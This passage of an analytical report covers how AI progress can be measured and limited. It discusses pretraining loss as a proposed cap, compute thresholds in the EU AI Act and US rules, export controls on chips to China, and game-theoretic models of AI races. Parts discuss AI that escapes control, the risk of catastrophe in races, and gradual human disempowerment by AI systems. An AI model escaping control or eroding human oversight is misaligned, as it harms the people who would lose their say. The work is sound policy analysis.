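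Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 per cent for the right token. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since been falling about seven times as fast.

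Prediction is a good candidate for an ends-independent measure. Leike and Hutter note that the choice of reference machine, which undermines the ranking of agents, has only a limited effect in pure prediction, because changing the machine changes an ideal predictor's number of errors by at most a constant. A better forecast also seems useful whatever one wants, by Good's theorem.

But that theorem compares a forecast with no forecast. The two blood tests had almost the same information content, also measured in nats, but doctors who feared different mistakes would have chosen different tests. Loss averages over tokens in the same way, so two models may have equal overall loss even though one is better at predicting figures in accounts and the other at predicting dialogue. An accountant and a novelist would then have good reason to prefer different models. Patel (2026) warns that two models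 with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a particular task.

The choice of text that the models have to predict also matters. OpenAI used a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The choice may not make much difference, at least for rough comparisons. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, got similar results for open-weight models with code, web pages and a mixture of other data.

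Loss per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 20 on the same sentence, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, though neither predicted the sentence better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily set up a shared test.

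A more serious difficulty is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and give useful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Ranking OpenAI's models by loss alone would therefore have missed most of what changed for their users in those years.

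Ivanov tried to measure how much progress in capability is not reflected in lower loss. Among open-weight models trained to reason, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as capability among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. He isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. If it does, lower loss reflects only about half of the progress.

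This matters because Pachocki wants to use perplexity to set limits as well as to make comparisons. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects transformative new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A single number appeals to him because developers can't write a test for a danger nobody has thought of, but they can decline to train models that are much better at predicting than any before.

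Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning creates its own problems in making models behave as intended.

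Larsen and colleagues describe a simple way to game the measure. A developer could build a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give that letter a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would catch this trick, but there could be subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating if a developer starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

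Even so, Larsen and colleagues think limits on perplexity would be better than none, because they want AI progress to slow down. Their support requires only that loss be a rough sign of danger, not that lower loss mean a better model for every purpose. Pachocki, Kaplan and these critics all assess the measure by how well it would serve a particular end, keeping AI development under control. A company looking for a model to answer its customers' letters has no reason to assess it that way.

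### Compute as an input

Compute is more plausibly useful for any end than capability is. Ann and Ben each found a prize in six arrangements out of eight when they could open two boxes. If they can open all three, each finds one in seven of the eight. Under no free lunch, search *methods* tie on average, but more compute allows more looks, and the option of another look can't hurt any searcher, whatever the boxes contain. Compute also transfers easily between uses, since a data centre that trains language models today can design proteins or forecast the weather tomorrow. It isn't perfectly uniform, because chips that do the same number of calculations per second may fetch data from memory at different speeds, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer.

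None of this means that a model is better because it used more compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer can match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the compute it used. Ranking the two models by compute would put the less efficient one first. Leslie White faced the same problem with energy.

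Several laws nevertheless use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then do more to assess and reduce risks. As a rule of thumb, each token of training data takes about six calculations for every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just above the threshold. A 2025 California law on the largest developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

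Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, nobody has to agree on a set of tests, and at any one time, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But the figure leaves out data quality, the efficiency of the training method, and the compute a model uses when it answers. The last of these matters because many recent models do much better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer. As methods improve, models below a fixed threshold will eventually match earlier models that exceeded it.

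Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the training-compute threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. Crossing the threshold gives officials a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't establish that the model is more capable than one just below.

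An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and that President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The officials who wrote the order were worried about engineered diseases, and for that purpose they treated a thousandth of the compute as enough to warrant attention.

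## Why rivals with different ends compete for the same means

In November 2026, the US government set a compute threshold for a different purpose, to keep compute away from a rival.

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them. A company in Beijing could, for example, train a model on Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The US government tried to stop this with a new rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly what 760 of Nvidia's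 H100 chips provide. Data centres that already sold more than this to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions, and to prevent uses of American technology that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says the wider chip ban is meant to keep an edge over China in AI.

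The rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that suggest videos or products, but its threshold is based on processing power rather than purpose. This makes sense because compute can easily be switched from one use to another. To support the rule, American officials only need to think that compute would help China get whatever it wants in five years, and that some of what it wants would be bad for the United States. Chinese companies likewise want the chips because they will be useful for whatever plans the companies make. Two sides can therefore compete for compute even if they share no ends and know very little about each other's.

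The first reports of the rule's effects come mostly from unnamed sources. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot gave up a deal to use chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The rule could also further delay the next large model from another developer, Z.AI, which was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. But Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times the size, so it may make up for some of the missing chips. The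 Business Times adds that Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones.

### Absolute gains and relative advantage

If those American clients sign up, the world will have as much compute as before, but Americans will have more of it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one cares about *absolute gains* (having more of a means than before) or *relative advantage* (having more of it than a rival).

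*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the two together in a formula for a state's security:

$$U^i = m^i - \psi\, m^j$$

Here $m^i$ is the state's own AI capability, $m^j$ is its rival's, and $\psi$ (psi) is how much each unit of the rival's capability hurts the state. Suppose a new method gives both sides 10 more units of capability. If $\psi$ is 0.5, each side is 5 better off. If $\psi$ is 1, neither side is better or worse off. If $\psi$ is 1.5, each side is 5 worse off, even though both have more of a means that helps with almost any end.

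The formula also shows what a government gives up by denying a rival something. Suppose an export ban would reduce one side from 100 units to 95, through lost sales and research, and its rival from 80 to 50. The ban changes the first side's score by 30ψ − 5, so it is worthwhile only if ψ is greater than one sixth.

This weight is harder to find than the exchange rate between energy and compute, because no market sets it. It depends on what both sides want and how they expect each other to behave. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. The weight also depends on how the rival uses its resources. If a Chinese laboratory spends its compute on finding a cancer drug, American patients may be better off, so ψ would be negative for that use.

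Even measuring a lead is difficult. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can't count AI systems as easily as planes or missiles. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and go to war each expecting to win.

### A method that is best for each side and worse for both

Suppose a republic of monks and a republic of traders share a coast. The monks want to be left in peace, and the traders want open ports. Each is considering an AI system that would run its navy much better than officers can, but would be expensive and sometimes fail badly. If only one republic adopts the system, it can impose its terms on the other. If both do, their advantages cancel out, and they are left with the expense and the risk of failure. The table scores each outcome by each side's own ends, with the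 monks' score first.

| | Traders restrain | Traders adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Monks restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Monks adopt** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the traders hold back, the monks get 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If the traders adopt, the monks get 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Adopting is better for the monks either way, and the same is true for the traders. So both adopt and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

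The argument uses only the order of each side's scores. Multiplying all the monks' scores by ten would not change the conclusion, so nobody has to decide how much peace is worth relative to open ports. This avoids the problem with the totals in the heating example.

The two republics have quite different ends, yet the system is the better choice for each whatever the other does. Ellul's comparison with seeing that 4 is greater than 3 fits almost exactly, since those are the monks' two scores if the traders restrain. But by both republics' ends, the outcome where neither has the system is better than the outcome where both do. By the standard of dominance, then, the system is "superior whatever the ends" only when each republic's choice is considered separately, and it is inferior as a joint choice.

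A historian who later found AI navies everywhere would have evidence only that neither side could risk being without one while the other had one, not that AI navies had served everyone's ends better than officers did.

### *Racing to the precipice*

The table leaves out how many rivals there are, how much they dislike one another's success and what they know. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes all three in a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

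Each of $n$ teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

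Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and μ is 1. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth $s$ more to it than losing, so it gains $0.01s$. It also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, or half the time, and so costs it 0.005. Cutting safety pays as long as $s$ is above one half, and both teams end up there. Each has the same chance of winning as if neither had cut anything, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time. In general, the teams settle at

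$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ because a large spread in skill means that a team can gain little by skimping.

The table below applies the model's formulas with μ set at 2, and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
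|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Competing teams are always safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts back on safety to compensate, and a leader does the same to stay in front if it knows the runner-up is close.

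The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

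In the model, winning is worth 1 to a team whatever the team wants, which is the idea of a convergent instrumental good. This alone doesn't produce a race, because without enmity every team takes full precautions, however useful the AI would be. Teams race because their ends conflict, and how bad the race gets depends on how strongly they conflict.

### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues capped enmity at 1, so in their model a disaster is never worse than the worst kind of defeat, and nobody prefers disaster to a rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be worse than defeat. They consider two states that can either race to build superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control of it, or pause until it is safe.

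We can see what changes in a simplified version of their model with two evenly matched states. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and both states lose $C$ in a catastrophe. Suppose a state that pauses while its rival races still has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, because nobody knows which route will work. Each entry gives one state's expected payoff.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
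|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| **Race** | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Whatever the rival does, racing is better if $C$ is below 1.5, as in the navy example, and pausing is better if $C$ is above 7.5. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, so they may settle on both pausing or both racing. Roussel and colleagues find a fourth possibility when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

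The middle range is what game theorists call a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be one, because each would prefer that nobody build something likely to start a war or escape control. If so, the same two states, with the same ends and the same technology, could end up with or without superintelligence, depending on what each expects the other to do.

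In the model Tan (2025) presents in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous AI. The table shows how this can happen. If a state that pauses has no chance of finishing first, then against a rival that races it gets −0.15$C$ by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15$C$ by racing. The loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so the state should race however large $C$ is.

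The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, so restraint achieves nothing. That seems right when a side can't influence its rival's behaviour, but it overlooks the possibility that the rival would stop if the other side did. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making developers liable for the damage they cause and having winners share the prize, which would make relative advantage matter less.

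In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that respond to each other over time. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. An increase in a firm's own capability raises its profit by more than an equal increase in its rival's capability lowers it, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

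Only racing is stable when its risk of disaster is low, only pacing (keeping in step with safety research) when the risk is high, and both when it is in between. Suppose two firms at the same level could raise their profits by 4 per cent a year at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as they can. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by about 2 percentage points a year. By the formulas in Fudenberg and Koh, both firms still earn more by pacing once racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 2 per cent, even if neither cares about anyone else's losses. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more informally that the faster capabilities advance, the less time researchers have to make each level of AI safe before the next arrives.

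The two models also treat information differently. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can use that knowledge to check that a rival is holding back. Their model seems closer to the situation of AI companies today, and to the conditions that proposals such as Pachocki's limits on perplexity would need.

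### When fewer options are better

Rivalry can also make an extra option harmful to the side that has it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying more would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows this, and who would rather take $16,000 than not sell, has to accept.

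The bet only takes options away from the buyer, so it could never help him if the seller would name the same price regardless. It helps because the seller reacts to it. The proofs that a wider option set is never worse assume there is no such reaction. The tactic is also risky, because if the seller has made a similar bet not to accept less than $19,000, the two can't trade.

More means can be a handicap for the same reason. A government with a large reserve fund will have trouble convincing striking teachers that it can't afford a rise. A defender of generally useful means could reply that this government still has more options than a poor one, and could put the fund out of its own reach. But that would help in the negotiation only by making the money unavailable, and a poor government is already in that position.

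Keeping an option can also secure restraint. In some versions of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because the other would start racing if it didn't. A firm that gave up its ability to race could no longer deter the other with that threat. Whether an option is worth having therefore depends on what it leads the other side to do.

Seeking power needn't lead to conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any toppings just by asking, and one friend's power takes nothing from the others. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another, because one of them can then get what they want only if the others can't prevent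 it. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

Suppose the friends stop deferring but still all want mushrooms and peppers. None of them could now get the others to accept anchovies, so each has lost a lot of power in Tarsney's sense. Yet they eat the same pizza and have nothing to fight about. Counting each friend's options would therefore not have predicted whether they would quarrel.

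### Competition as a constraint on technical choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe used rivalry to defend a limited form of technological determinism, which he called *military-economic adaptationism*. He accepted that people shape particular technologies in many ways, as the critics had shown in case studies. But he argued that economic and military competition narrows the choice over longer periods and across whole societies. Groups that pass up methods that would make them richer or stronger tend to lose ground to groups that adopt them. They may be conquered or bought out, or they may copy the winners to avoid this.

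This would explain Ellul's warning that people who keep to traditional means will be defeated, since even monks who only want peace have to match the traders' navy.

But in this argument, methods serve a particular end, success against rivals. A method can be superior for that purpose and bad for most others, as the AI navies were. The constraint is also only as strong as the competition. From the 1630s, Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted foreign trade and forbade the building of large ocean-going ships, and they kept this up for two centuries. Western ships were already better in battle in 1800, but that put little pressure on Japan while no strong rival tried to force the country open. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan opened its ports within a few years and was soon building a modern navy.

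Competitors can also change which technologies give them an advantage. If two firms can sell only cars that pass a crash test, a cheaper design that fails the test no longer gives either an advantage. Rules like this are easier to enforce between firms under one government than between states.

### What the United States and China want from AI

If China and the United States both wanted above all to build superintelligence first, that shared goal would explain their competition for chips without any appeal to all-purpose means. American leaders often talk as if they have this goal. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. But they conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing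 to superintelligence.

Chinese policy gives this some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services, and aims for AI agents and devices to be very widely used by 2030. But a public plan may leave things out, and some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The US government has mixed aims too, since it also wants American companies to sell AI abroad.

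The evidence suggests that the two governments have different priorities, but it doesn't show how different. They compete for compute regardless, because a country that wants AI in every factory needs a lot of compute to *run* its models, even if it never trains the most advanced one. It could also use the same chips to train such a model if its priorities changed.

Different ends could matter more for whether the two sides can restrain themselves. Suppose the monks fear losing control of an AI navy, so that adopting it alone is worth only 2 to them instead of 4. They would now rather restrain themselves if the traders do. The traders' scores haven't changed, so they still adopt, and the monks adopt too because 1 is better than 0. One side that wants to win is enough to produce the bad outcome. It would even be enough for the monks to *believe* that the traders want to win, which is partly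 why Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could provoke one.

### Whose power it is

So far, this report has treated "the monks" and "the United States" as each having a single set of ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a reason to consider the people and institutions within such groups. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore bargain by striking or refusing to carry out orders. If AI systems come to do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to keep people content, and people will have less to bargain with.

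This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each replacement may look sensible, and competition makes it hard to refuse. A government that insists on human officials may fall behind one that doesn't, much as the monks would fall behind without an AI navy. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area can speed up losses in another, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the law.

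People can have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A country could also give every citizen a share in the companies that own the AI systems. These are good reasons to think people won't inevitably lose their influence, but votes and shares matter only while somebody enforces them. At present, a government that cancelled an election would need thousands of police officers and soldiers to go along with it. It would need far fewer if machines did their jobs.

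The usual measures of national power would not count such a change as a loss. Beckley's measure squares a country's output, so if AI systems doubled that output, the country's score would quadruple, whether or not its citizens had any say in how to use the extra output.
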